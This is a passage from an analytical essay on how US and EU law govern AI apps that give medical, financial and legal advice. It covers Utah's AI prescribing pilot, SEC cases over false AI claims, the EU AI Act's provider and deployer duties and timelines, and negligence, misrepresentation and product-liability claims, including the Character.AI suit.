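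Utah offers an app maker another way to introduce a medical product, with doctors checking its decisions. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, starting at $4.99 a month. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of supervision:

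| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The legal basis is a "regulatory mitigation" agreement, under which the state suspends specified rules for a company that follows an agreed plan. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and covers only the services in that plan. Nolla may not imply in its advertising that the state endorses its technology, though it may state facts about the arrangement. Nolla also may not disclaim liability in its terms for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output, and it had to submit those terms to the state before launch. The mole app's maker wrote its own disclaimer and did not submit it to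 any regulator.

The stages limit how many people an early fault can hurt, but they are only modest evidence of safety. By the 3/n rule, if physicians found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 without an error, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. That may be enough for acne creams, since a poor choice is usually easy to reverse.

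The same schedule would work badly for the mole app. If one photograph in 500 showed a melanoma, physicians would expect to see about one melanoma before moving to weekly samples. They would learn almost nothing about how often the app misses cancer, though they would learn a lot about how it handles harmless moles. A pilot would need more patients, or a much longer period in which a doctor reviewed every verdict.

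Doctors had already objected to an earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever someone makes clinical decisions "without appropriate physician oversight". The chair of Utah's medical board was concerned that the list of about 190 medications included blood thinners, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. State officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was approving every renewal during the first phase. That answers the objection only for the first phase, since both pilots are meant to test whether physicians can safely do less.

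Utah can suspend only its own rules. Nolla's agreement with the state leaves federal law in force and makes the company responsible for getting any federal permission it needs. If the FDA considered the prescribing software an unauthorised device, the agreement would be no defence.

### When a financial app becomes an investment adviser

The maker of a "retirement planner" app might have to follow the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which covers anyone in the business of advising others for compensation about securities such as shares, bonds and funds. A subscription fee counts as compensation. A budgeting app generally falls outside the Act because it gives no advice about securities.

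Whether an app's maker counts as an investment adviser depends largely on whether the advice is personal. The Investment Advisers Act excludes publishers of genuine financial publications of general and regular circulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to a newsletter publisher because every subscriber received the same impersonal advice, even though the SEC had revoked his registration as an adviser. An app that publishes a weekly article on index funds resembles that newsletter, but an app that recommends particular funds based on a user's age, savings and retirement date gives personal advice. Calling that advice "education" wouldn't make it less personal. Advertising the app as an "AI financial adviser" would also help regulators show that its maker is in the advice business.

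A company that meets the definition of an investment adviser must register unless an exemption applies. Small advisers generally register with a state, but one that advises clients exclusively through an interactive website or app can often register with the SEC. Registration requires disclosures about the business, its fees and its conflicts of interest, and advisers must act in their clients' best interests. The SEC doesn't test an adviser's model before accepting the registration, so registration is much weaker evidence of an app's accuracy than FDA clearance would be.

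False advertising is a separate violation. The SEC's Marketing Rule bars registered advisers from publishing untrue statements of material fact, or factual claims they have no reasonable basis to believe they could substantiate if the SEC asked. A registered app maker that advertises "forecasts as good as a professional's" therefore needs evidence for that claim, much as it would under the FTC's test.

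### Delphia, Global Predictions and later SEC cases

The SEC brought its first cases against investment advisers over false AI claims in March 2024. Delphia, a Toronto firm, had claimed to use clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies and trends were "about to make it big". According to the SEC (2024), Delphia made such claims between 2019 and 2023 but did not have the AI capabilities it described. It paid a $225,000 penalty.

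The San Francisco firm Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised expert AI-driven forecasts. The SEC found both claims false or misleading. It also found that the firm had falsely claimed to offer tax-loss harvesting, which means selling investments at a loss to reduce a tax bill, and that its client contract contained an unlawful clause limiting its liability, which added to the charges. Global Predictions paid $175,000 and said it had clarified its marketing, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Fines Two Firms for Bogus Artificial Intelligence Claims* (2024). Neither Global Predictions nor the other firm fined admitted or denied the findings.

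The SEC relied on sections 206(2) and 206(4) of the Advisers Act, as Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024) explains. Courts do not require proof of intent under section 206(2), so careless marketing can violate it.

These cases are an imperfect guide to apps built on general models. Delphia lacked the AI it advertised, whereas a company that rents a leading model can truthfully say it uses advanced AI. Such a company is more likely to violate the rules by claiming, without evidence, that the AI gives good financial advice. The rule on substantiation covers that claim, but the two settlements mostly concern simpler false claims.

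The SEC later brought similar cases. In October 2024 it settled with Rimar Capital over false claims about automated AI trading. In January 2025 it settled, without a fine, with Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company that had failed to tell investors that the AI voice system it promoted belonged, for a time, to another company. Presto's situation is closer to that of an app maker selling another company's model, although the charge protected Presto's shareholders, not the restaurants' customers. In April 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had raised over $42 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases when contract workers were doing so by hand. An app maker that exaggerates its technology to raise money can therefore face the SEC even if it gives no investment advice.

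### Does vague advertising protect consumers?

An app maker that reads these rules will see an advantage in promising less. The mole app's maker could choose among several descriptions:

| Description | What the app does | Likely position under FDA rules |
|---|---|---|
| "As accurate as a dermatologist" | Judges whether a mole looks benign | A device, with the advertisement as evidence |
| "Your skin confidence companion" | Judges whether a mole looks benign | Still a device, but harder to spot from the advertisement |
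| "Helps you build sun-safe habits" | Reminds users to avoid strong sun | A wellness product |

Moving from the first description to the third protects users because the app stops giving verdicts that might be wrong, whereas moving to the second changes only the advertisement. The FDA can still consider what the app does under the second description, but someone has to open it and upload a photograph to see that. An official searching store listings for "melanoma" or "dermatologist" would find the app with the first description sooner.

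Vaguer wording may still do some good. Someone who buys a "skin companion" has less reason to cancel a dermatology appointment than someone who believes they have bought a dermatologist's equal. But both users eventually read "looks benign" on the screen, and that may influence them more than an advertisement they saw weeks earlier. A researcher could test this by giving two groups the same app under different names and comparing how many people with a suspicious mole see a doctor.

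The rules can also discourage app makers from publishing useful information. A company that tested its app on biopsied moles and published the number of cancers the app missed could satisfy the FTC, but the same figures would be strong evidence for the FDA that the company intended the app to detect cancer. A rival that tested nothing and promised "skin confidence" would leave less evidence of that intent. The FDA's list of acceptable wellness claims even includes one that no buyer could measure, improving the flow of "qi" (a form of energy in traditional Chinese medicine).

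A defender of the FDA's approach would reply that a company with good results should submit them to the agency, because clearance lets it advertise abilities that untested rivals cannot lawfully claim. This gives companies a reason to test their apps, but only if the FDA stops those rivals from making the same claims. The agency sends so few warning letters that an honest company may pay for trials and wait for clearance while its competitors sell untested apps with the same claims.

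In finance, regulation depends mainly on whether the advice is personal. To stay outside the Advisers Act, a company generally has to change its product so that everyone gets the same information, not just make its advertising vaguer. Users lose advice that might have suited them, but they are also less likely to mistake a general article for a recommendation about their own savings.

The FDA's discussion paper suggests ranking medical devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of an error could be. The way an app describes itself would then matter less, because telling a user that something "looks benign" would be ranked at the same risk whether the app called itself a dermatologist or a companion. But the ranking would apply only to products that already count as devices, so the FDA would still have to decide what the maker intended.

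## How EU law assigns duties by advertised purpose

EU regulators, like the FDA, start from the purpose a company gives its product. Apart from its bans, the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and an app's intended purpose largely determines whether it counts as high-risk. Those duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. Older EU laws on medical devices and unfair advertising already apply, and the mole app appears to break both.

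### Why the app maker is usually the provider

Under the AI Act, a company that builds an AI model into an app is usually a provider, not a deployer, even though software companies call this "deploying" the model. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A deployer, in the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, is someone "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. A company that sells a mole-checking app to clinics is therefore a provider, and a clinic whose nurses use the app is a deployer.

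An app maker that provides a high-risk system but thinks it is only a deployer will badly underestimate its duties under the EU AI Act. A provider has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, while a deployer mostly has to use it as instructed.

The model company is also a provider, but of a "general-purpose AI model", which the Act covers with separate rules. A model becomes an AI system once someone adds the parts that let people use it, such as an interface. OpenAI provides a model when it rents one to an app maker, and a system when it offers ChatGPT to the public. The mole app's maker rents a model, adds its own system prompt and screens, and sells the result under its own name, so it is the provider of a new AI system.

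Someone who uses an app to check a mole at home is not a deployer, because the use is personal. A consumer app may therefore have no deployer, and no professional to review the result before the user acts on it. An online clinic that builds an app and uses it on its own patients can be both provider and deployer.

### The advertisement as part of the definition

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, promotional or sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Advertising is therefore part of the EU definition, whereas US regulators treat it as evidence of what a company intended. If an app's store listing promises a dermatologist but its technical documents describe a "skin diary", both descriptions count.

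The Act distinguishes intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside that purpose. An app that identifies garden plants does not become a medical product if people start using it to photograph moles on their skin.

The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. Each provider classifies its own system, and the national market surveillance authorities that enforce product rules supervise these classifications.

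Annex III of the Act lists some of the high-risk uses. For these, the European Commission considers that adding a human reviewer does not change the classification, because the system's purpose stays the same. A company that sells loan-scoring software can't avoid the high-risk rules by requiring a bank employee to approve each decision. The provider can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, such as sorting documents into folders, but not if the system recommends an outcome for a particular case.

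### Repurposing a general system

Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes the intended purpose of an existing AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The rule expressly covers general-purpose systems. For example, a chain of beauty salons might subscribe to an ordinary office chatbot, instruct it to assess skin photographs and offer it to customers as a mole checker. The chain would become the provider of a high-risk system, even though it wrote no software, because the chatbot's maker never sold it for that purpose.

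The mole app's maker would be a provider even without Article 25(1)(c), because it built its own system around a rented model. That rule matters more to businesses that customise or relabel a finished chatbot.

When responsibility moves in this way, the original provider stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, specifies that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing, all of which would be useful for validating a medical app.

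The duty to help has a large exception. According to *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*, which reproduces the amended text, it does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. A company that rules out medical use therefore owes less help to the salon chain than a company that says nothing. It would be odd to make companies help customers who are breaking their terms, but the exception puts the chain's own customers at some risk, because the business assessing their moles has to discover the chatbot's weaknesses by itself.

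Article 25(4) imposes a separate duty that applies more directly to the mole app. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the supplier will give. The July amendment added "AI model" to the list of components, so a rented model clearly counts. Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk uses, although a supplier can avoid the duty by refusing the customer.

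The paragraph exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models, so it seems to cover a company that releases an open-weight model. It is hard to see how that company could sign an agreement with everyone who downloads the model. A company that rents out its model may also not know that a customer has built a high-risk system. The mole app's maker could send the company photographs of skin for months without mentioning the advertisement.

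The Commission has promised separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle some of this. Its AI Office was still developing them in June 2026, according to the think tank CERRE's report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. No draft appeared to be public in early December.

### What providers and deployers must do

The provider of a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks, test it against metrics chosen in advance, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale. Under Article 15, the system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions, which it cannot do without testing the system.

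Some of these duties are hard to meet for a company that rents its model. Article 10 sets quality standards for the data used to train and test a high-risk system, including how well the data represent the people the system will be used on. The model company chose the training data, and an app maker usually can't inspect them. The mole app's maker could collect its own test photographs of dark skin, but it would need the model company's help to describe the training photographs. The written agreement under Article 25(4) is supposed to solve this problem.

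Deployers have a shorter list under Article 26. A clinic or bank that uses a high-risk system must:

- follow the provider's instructions and assign trained, competent people to oversee the system;
- make sure that any data it controls and feeds into the system are relevant and representative;
- monitor the system, stop using it if it appears dangerous, and report serious incidents;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months;
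- tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

Under Article 27, some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance pricing. It covers only Annex III uses, so a bank would have to assess its credit-scoring system, but a public hospital would not have to assess a mole checker that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

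### Medical apps

A medical app usually becomes high-risk through medical device law. To qualify, according to the European Commission, the AI system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws that the AI Act names, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product. The Medical Device Regulation is one of the named laws. Consumer products are not exempt.

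The Medical Device Regulation's own definition of intended purpose also includes promotional materials. Like US law, the regulation covers software intended for diagnosis but not lifestyle software. Under Rule 11, software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. It is in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. The maker of software in class IIa or above needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

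A few medical apps fall into class I, the lowest risk class, where the maker usually certifies the product itself. These apps are medical devices but not high-risk AI systems. Medical apps in higher classes cannot use the AI Act's exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, because it applies only to Annex III uses.

The mole app gives a diagnosis, so it is a device of at least class IIa, and arguably higher, since a missed melanoma can kill. Its maker already needs a certificate and clinical evidence, whatever the AI Act adds later. The Medical Device Regulation prohibits advertising that misleads people about a device's performance, so claiming without evidence that the app matches a dermatologist would be unlawful even if the app had a certificate, and despite the disclaimer in its terms.

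Annex III separately lists AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency, even if it is not a medical device. One European Commission example is a chatbot that assesses the severity and urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service. A consumer symptom checker that advises some users to call an ambulance fits less clearly, because it doesn't decide whom the ambulance service helps first. Such a checker would more often count as high-risk because it is a medical device.

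### Financial apps

Annex III covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or establishes their credit score, except AI used to detect financial fraud. It also covers AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance, but not for car or home insurance. The Commission's draft includes private long-term care insurance and some personal pension products in the insurance category.

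An app that gives personal investment advice generally falls outside both categories, since it does not score people's credit or price their insurance. The European Commission also excludes buying shares and other securities from the "essential" services that the credit rule protects. It treats a system that assesses whether a product suits a customer as outside that rule, provided the assessment is not used to judge creditworthiness. A chatbot that tells loan applicants how particular answers might affect their chances is also outside the rule if the lender does not use it to assess them.

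Financial law still applies to the maker of an AI "retirement planner". Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a company that gives personal recommendations about financial instruments generally needs a licence from a national regulator. It must check that its advice suits the client, and its marketing must be fair, clear and not misleading. As under the US Advisers Act, a general article that goes to every reader usually doesn't count as personal advice.

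### Legal apps

Annex III classifies AI as high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. According to the European Commission, this category excludes systems for the parties to a case and their lawyers, because neither acts on behalf of a court. A program that tells a tenant what to argue in a small-claims case is therefore not high-risk, although a program that drafts the judge's decision would be.

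National rules on legal services may still apply, and they vary between countries. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that an online contract generator was not a legal service, because it assembled standard clauses for typical situations without examining the user's own case. A company whose chatbot discusses a tenant's actual dispute with a landlord would find it harder to rely on that reasoning.

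The Annex III list mostly covers decisions that institutions make about people. It is reasonable to put the heaviest duties there, because a bank's credit score can keep someone from getting a mortgage whether or not they trust it, whereas a user can ignore a chatbot's advice. But the list does little for people who follow bad advice because they can't afford a second opinion, and the AI Act leaves most of that harm to other laws. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses to it.

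| Advertised product | High-risk under the AI Act? | Other main rules |
|---|---|---|
| App that judges moles | Yes, as a certified medical device | Medical device law |
| Sun-safety reminder | No | Consumer law |
| Credit-scoring system for a bank | Yes, listed | Banking and consumer credit law |
| Personal investment adviser | Generally no | Licensing under MiFID II |
| Tool that drafts judgments for courts | Yes, listed | Court procedure |
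| Chatbot that advises tenants | Generally no | National rules on legal services |

### Unfair commercial practices

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 EU law that member states put into their national law, applies to every app in the table that a company sells to consumers. Much as under the FTC's deception test, a false or misleading advertisement breaks the law if it is likely to affect a decision such as whether to buy. The directive also protects particularly vulnerable groups if the trader could foresee the advertisement's effect on them.

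Article 12 of the directive is the nearest EU equivalent of the American substantiation rule. Under it, a court or authority can require a company to prove its factual claims, and can treat a claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or inadequate. Courts also have this power in civil proceedings to stop an unfair practice, which consumer groups and competitors can bring in many countries. These claimants would be better placed than the private plaintiffs in *King Bio*, who had to prove that the advertisement was false.

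The directive also bans some practices whether or not they influence anyone. One is giving the impression that a product can legally be sold when it can't. A regulator could apply that ban to the mole app, which is on sale in app stores without the certificate it needs.

Consumers harmed by an unfair practice can seek remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract. Users with physical injuries can also turn to the EU's Product Liability Directive. Each country sets its own fines, but in coordinated action against a practice that affects several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in those countries.

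### When the marketing contradicts the terms

Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a company can't avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" effectively promotes those uses. Any limit has to be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials.

A lender's software supplier, for example, could not write "not for credit decisions" in its terms and then publish a case study about a bank that approves loans twice as fast. This closes a loophole and follows fairly naturally from a definition of intended purpose that includes sales materials.

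A more debatable rule in the same paragraph covers companies that present a system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A system could therefore be high-risk even if the company never mentioned a use such as credit scoring.

Model companies that sell their own chatbots face the most risk from this approach. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that many of them advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, and warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms may not be enough to avoid high-risk status. Legal research is probably the weakest of these examples, since the draft excludes tools for lawyers, but recruitment is clearly on the high-risk list.

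Paragraph 12 has less effect on a company that only rents out a model, because the high-risk categories apply to AI systems and a model on its own is not one. It also probably can't make a general chatbot a high-risk medical product, because the chatbot would first have to be a medical device, and the European Commission accepts that the AI Act does not extend device law to new products. The paragraph matters most for credit, insurance, hiring and the other uses in Annex III.

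There are good legal arguments against the rule on silence. The Act bases high-risk status on the use a provider intends and deals separately with uses the provider can only foresee, but paragraph 12 treats some foreseeable uses as intended. The rule also fits badly with Article 25(1)(c), under which a general-purpose system can start outside the high-risk category and enter it when someone else gives it a new purpose. If most general chatbots were high-risk from the start, that provision would rarely apply.

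A defender of the draft would reply that a company shouldn't profit from selling a general-purpose product without accepting responsibility for any particular use. Model companies know that banks and employers are among their customers, and they can easily write a clear exclusion.

However, cautious companies will probably exclude high-risk uses everywhere, including in their advertising. That would make the advertising more honest, but it would also trigger the exception in Article 25(2), so these companies would no longer have to share test access or known failure modes with anyone who repurposed their systems. It is still unclear whether an exclusion is "clearly specified" under that exception if the company's own marketing contradicts it, but it would make little sense for a clause that fails under paragraph 12 to succeed under Article 25.

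A model company that wants high-stakes customers could instead sell them a separate version, with documentation and a written agreement, and keep the exclusion for everyone else. The rules would then do some good, because app makers in medicine and finance would have a reason to pay for that version.

### Telling users that they are talking to AI

Article 50 applies to apps whether or not they are high-risk. Since August 2, 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* explains. They don't have to tell people when this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. It may be obvious in an app called "AI Lawyer". It might not be in the mole app, because some real services send users' photographs to a human dermatologist, and "as accurate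 as a dermatologist" doesn't reveal whether a person or an AI examines them.

An app maker that tells its chatbot never to admit to being an AI, as one commercial prompt examined by Lin and colleagues did, would clearly risk violating Article 50. But Article 50 does little about accuracy, because a chatbot can disclose that it is an AI and still claim abilities it lacks. The article also requires providers to mark AI-generated content, including text, in a machine-readable format. Systems already on the market before August had until December 2 to comply.

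The European Commission's *AI Act* lists harmful manipulation and deception among the practices the Act bans entirely. The ban took effect in February 2025 and covers deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm. It might cover a chatbot designed to convince depressed people that it is a licensed psychiatrist. Because the ban concerns what the AI system does, it probably doesn't cover an exaggerated accuracy figure in a store listing.

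### Fines and who imposes them

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 or most provider or deployer duties is €15 million or 3%. The July amendment extended this maximum to Articles 25(2) and 25(4), so a model company can be fined for withholding help it is required to give. Giving the authorities false or misleading information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%.

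The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for a large company and the lower for a small one. If the mole app had 4,000 subscribers and no other income, its annual turnover would be about $480,000, and the largest fine at the 3% level would be about $14,400. An AI model company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million for a breach at the same level. The small app maker has more to fear from an order to take its product off the market than from a fine.

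National authorities would oversee the mole app. The AI Office has sole responsibility when the same company builds both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but not for medical devices and certain other regulated products. A model company that launched its own certified mole checker would therefore answer to national authorities for it.

### What applies now

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 25 and the deployer duties belong to the same part of the Act, so the postponement covers them too.

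| Rule | Who must comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair advertising and medical device law | App makers | Already in force |
| Documentation for companies that build on a model | Model companies | August 2, 2025 |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | App makers | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as credit scoring | Providers and deployers | December 2, 2027 |
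| High-risk rules for regulated products, such as medical devices | Providers and deployers | August 2, 2028 |

The most useful duty for app makers in the AI Act today is in Article 53, which requires a model company to give businesses that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. Unlike the duty in Article 25(2), it still applies when the company rules out high-risk uses, although many open-weight models are exempt. The European Commission has been able to fine model companies for breaching it since August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

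A company can also delay its duty to comply with the high-risk rules by launching early, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only once its design changes significantly. A mole-checking app launched in 2027 could therefore stay exempt after August 2028, though medical device law would still apply. Apps that run on another company's model may not stay exempt for long, because model companies retire old versions and the apps then have to replace them. It is unclear whether replacing the model counts as a significant change.

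App makers preparing for these dates still lack much of the guidance. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one technical standard for high-risk systems was available, and it covers quality management. Comments on the draft classification guidelines closed on July 23. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, but none appeared to be available in early December, so paragraph 12 could still change.

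## Who pays when a user is harmed

Regulators can fine an app maker or stop it from selling an app, but the people the app harmed often get nothing from either action. A user whose melanoma went untreated usually has to sue for compensation. In the United States, such suits rely mostly on state law, which varies. A lawyer would normally bring several claims at once.

| Claim | What the user must prove | Must the company be at fault? | Does it cover purely financial loss? |
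|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused the harm | Yes | Seldom |
| Misrepresentation | A false factual claim that the user reasonably relied on | Usually | Yes |
| Broken promise | An advertised fact that was part of the deal and was untrue | No | Yes, but the terms may cap it |
| Defective product | An unsafe design or inadequate warning that caused the harm | In theory, no | Generally no |

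### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a user must show that the app maker owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the harm. The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to a chatbot character, died by suicide. Under Florida law, someone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and is in a position to control it owes a duty of care. The judge found that Garcia had alleged enough to meet that test by claiming that the defendants knew of the app's dangers when they released it.

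Selling a cancer checker without testing it is good evidence of carelessness. The advertising can also raise the standard the company has to meet. Courts generally expect people who offer professional services to show the ordinary skill of that profession, so they may compare a company that claims to match dermatologists with an ordinary dermatologist.

Causation is harder to prove. A user of the mole app would have to show that the mole was already cancerous when they photographed it, that they would have seen a doctor if the app had not reassured them, and that earlier treatment would have helped. They would also need a record of what the app told them, but a cancer can take months to be diagnosed, and a model company may have deleted its logs within 30 days.

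Suppose the user had a 40% chance of survival on the day of the photograph and a 10% chance by the time a doctor found the cancer. If the user died, the family would recover nothing for the death under the traditional rule, because the user would probably have died anyway. Some states instead compensate for the lost chance. If full damages were $1 million, the family could recover 30% of that, or $300,000. Courts developed the lost-chance rule for medical malpractice, and it is unclear whether they would extend it to an app.

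Users may also try to base a claim on a breach of the regulatory rules. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety law counts as carelessness in itself. The court in *Garcia* let such a claim proceed under a Florida law that protects children online. A mole app user could similarly argue that selling an unauthorised medical device is negligent. Courts disagree about that argument, because Congress left enforcement of the device rules to the government.

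### False claims and broken promises

A misrepresentation claim concerns the advertisement. For fraud, the user must usually show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. Under the usual American definition, a company can also commit fraud by implying that it has a basis for a statement when it knows it has none. An app maker that hasn't tested its app is therefore at some risk of liability for fraud even if it believes its slogan. For bodily injury, some states hold a seller liable for a false public statement about a product's quality even if the seller was honest and careful.

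The user must have relied on the claim, so someone who downloaded the mole app without noticing the slogan has a weak case. The complaint may also have to say specifically what the user believed. In *Garcia*, the plaintiff's son had talked to a character described as a licensed therapist, but the judge noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that he believed any of the therapist characters held a licence. Her claim under Florida's deceptive practices law survived because she alleged that he thought the characters were real.

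An advertisement can also become part of the contract. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, a seller's factual statement about a product is a binding promise if it is part of the basis of the deal. This is true even if the seller was careful and never used the word "guarantee". Courts disagree about whether a subscription app counts as goods, but ordinary contract law can give a similar result.

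The user still has to prove that the promise was untrue. One missed melanoma does not prove that an app is less accurate than a dermatologist, since dermatologists miss some too. The user would need evidence of how the app performs across many moles, which the app maker never collected.

### When an app counts as a defective product

Product liability appeals to injured people because, in principle, being careful is no defence for the maker. But many states require the user to identify a safer design the maker could have used, which makes the case resemble negligence.

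The app must first count as a product, and courts don't generally treat information as one. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, eaten what they picked and needed liver transplants, because it would not treat the book's contents as a defective product. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product.

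The judge in *Garcia* similarly held that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering and pausing while typing. The judge also cited a Florida ruling that treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver whom the app had allegedly distracted.

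A mole app user would therefore have a stronger claim against the app's design than against a sentence on the screen. The app might accept blurred photographs, or force the model to give a verdict when it should refer the user to a doctor. The company would reply that "looks benign" is information, like a paragraph in the mushroom book. The user seems to have the better argument, because the app examines one person's photograph and reports a result, much as a measuring instrument does. An app that explains eviction law in general terms is closer to a book.

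### Disclaimers, arbitration and Section 230

The line "this app gives no medical advice" does not waive the user's right to sue, but it can help the company argue that the user was unreasonable to rely on the app's answer, or was partly to blame for not seeing a doctor. It helps less against a claim that the company broke a promise, because under the Uniform Commercial Code a disclaimer generally cannot cancel a factual promise that it contradicts.

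Some apps' terms contain a waiver. Courts often enforce waivers for recreational activities such as skiing but are more reluctant when people need the service. In 1963, California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required a patient to sign. People need an app that checks moles more than they need skiing but less than they need a hospital, so a court could decide either way.

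Under the Florida law that *Garcia* applied, a user who sues over an inadequate warning generally cannot blame its wording for the injury if they never read it. A mole app user who never opened the terms containing the disclaimer should therefore argue that the warning belonged next to the app's assessment of the mole.

An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and most such clauses also prohibit class actions. The US Supreme Court upheld clauses that do both in 2011. They block most small claims, which are seldom worth bringing individually. Someone with a serious injury can still win in arbitration, but the decision is usually private and sets no precedent, so it doesn't help the next injured user. The clause does not bind regulators, and a user can challenge it by showing that the sign-up screen hid the terms.

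Section 230's protection for content posted by others should not cover the app maker's own slogan. It may not cover the app's answers either. The app maker could argue that they came from the model company, but a court may well find that the app maker helped create them, because it chose the model, wrote its instructions and displayed the answers as its own. The defendants in *Garcia* relied mainly on the First Amendment and on the argument that an app is not a product.

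### Why financial losses are harder to recover

A legal app might give a tenant the wrong filing deadline, causing her to lose a $30,000 claim against her landlord. The error may be as careless as missing a patient's melanoma, but the tenant has fewer ways to recover her money than the patient would.

Product liability in the United States generally covers injuries to people and damage to other property, but not purely financial loss. Courts leave that loss to contract law, reasoning that buyers and sellers can agree on who bears the risk and adjust the price. This reasoning fits two businesses negotiating over a machine much better than it fits a tenant who can only accept an app's standard terms. Courts also worry about open-ended liability, since one mistake can cost many people money.

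Negligence law is similarly limited because a company generally has no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. Lawyers do owe that duty to their clients, and a company that sells an "AI lawyer" should arguably owe it to subscribers, but the tenant would have to persuade a court of that. She could also sue for negligent misrepresentation, which covers false information that a business carelessly supplies to guide particular people's financial decisions. Some states restrict that claim to certain professions or relationships.

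That leaves the contract, which the company wrote. Terms of service often cap damages at what the customer paid over the previous year, or about $120 at the mole app's price. The Uniform Commercial Code presumes that a limit on damages for bodily injury from consumer goods is unfair, but it has no such presumption for financial loss. An injured mole app user may escape the cap, but the tenant would be limited to $120 for her $30,000 loss.

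### The model company as supplier of a component

Injured users have a reason to sue the model company, which usually has far more money than the app maker. But US law treats the supplier of a component more leniently than the maker of the finished product. For example, a company that makes sound bolts is generally not liable when a customer uses them to build a dangerous ladder, because it cannot supervise every use of its bolts.

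*Garcia* sets out two main ways to hold the supplier liable. The first applies when the component itself was defective and caused the harm. The second can apply even if the component was sound. It requires that the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, and that this integration made the product defective and caused the injury. Designing a part to fit the product is not enough to meet the second test. The judge cited an earlier case in which a company had worked with the carmaker Saturn on the design of its seats but had not substantially participated in integrating them into the cars.

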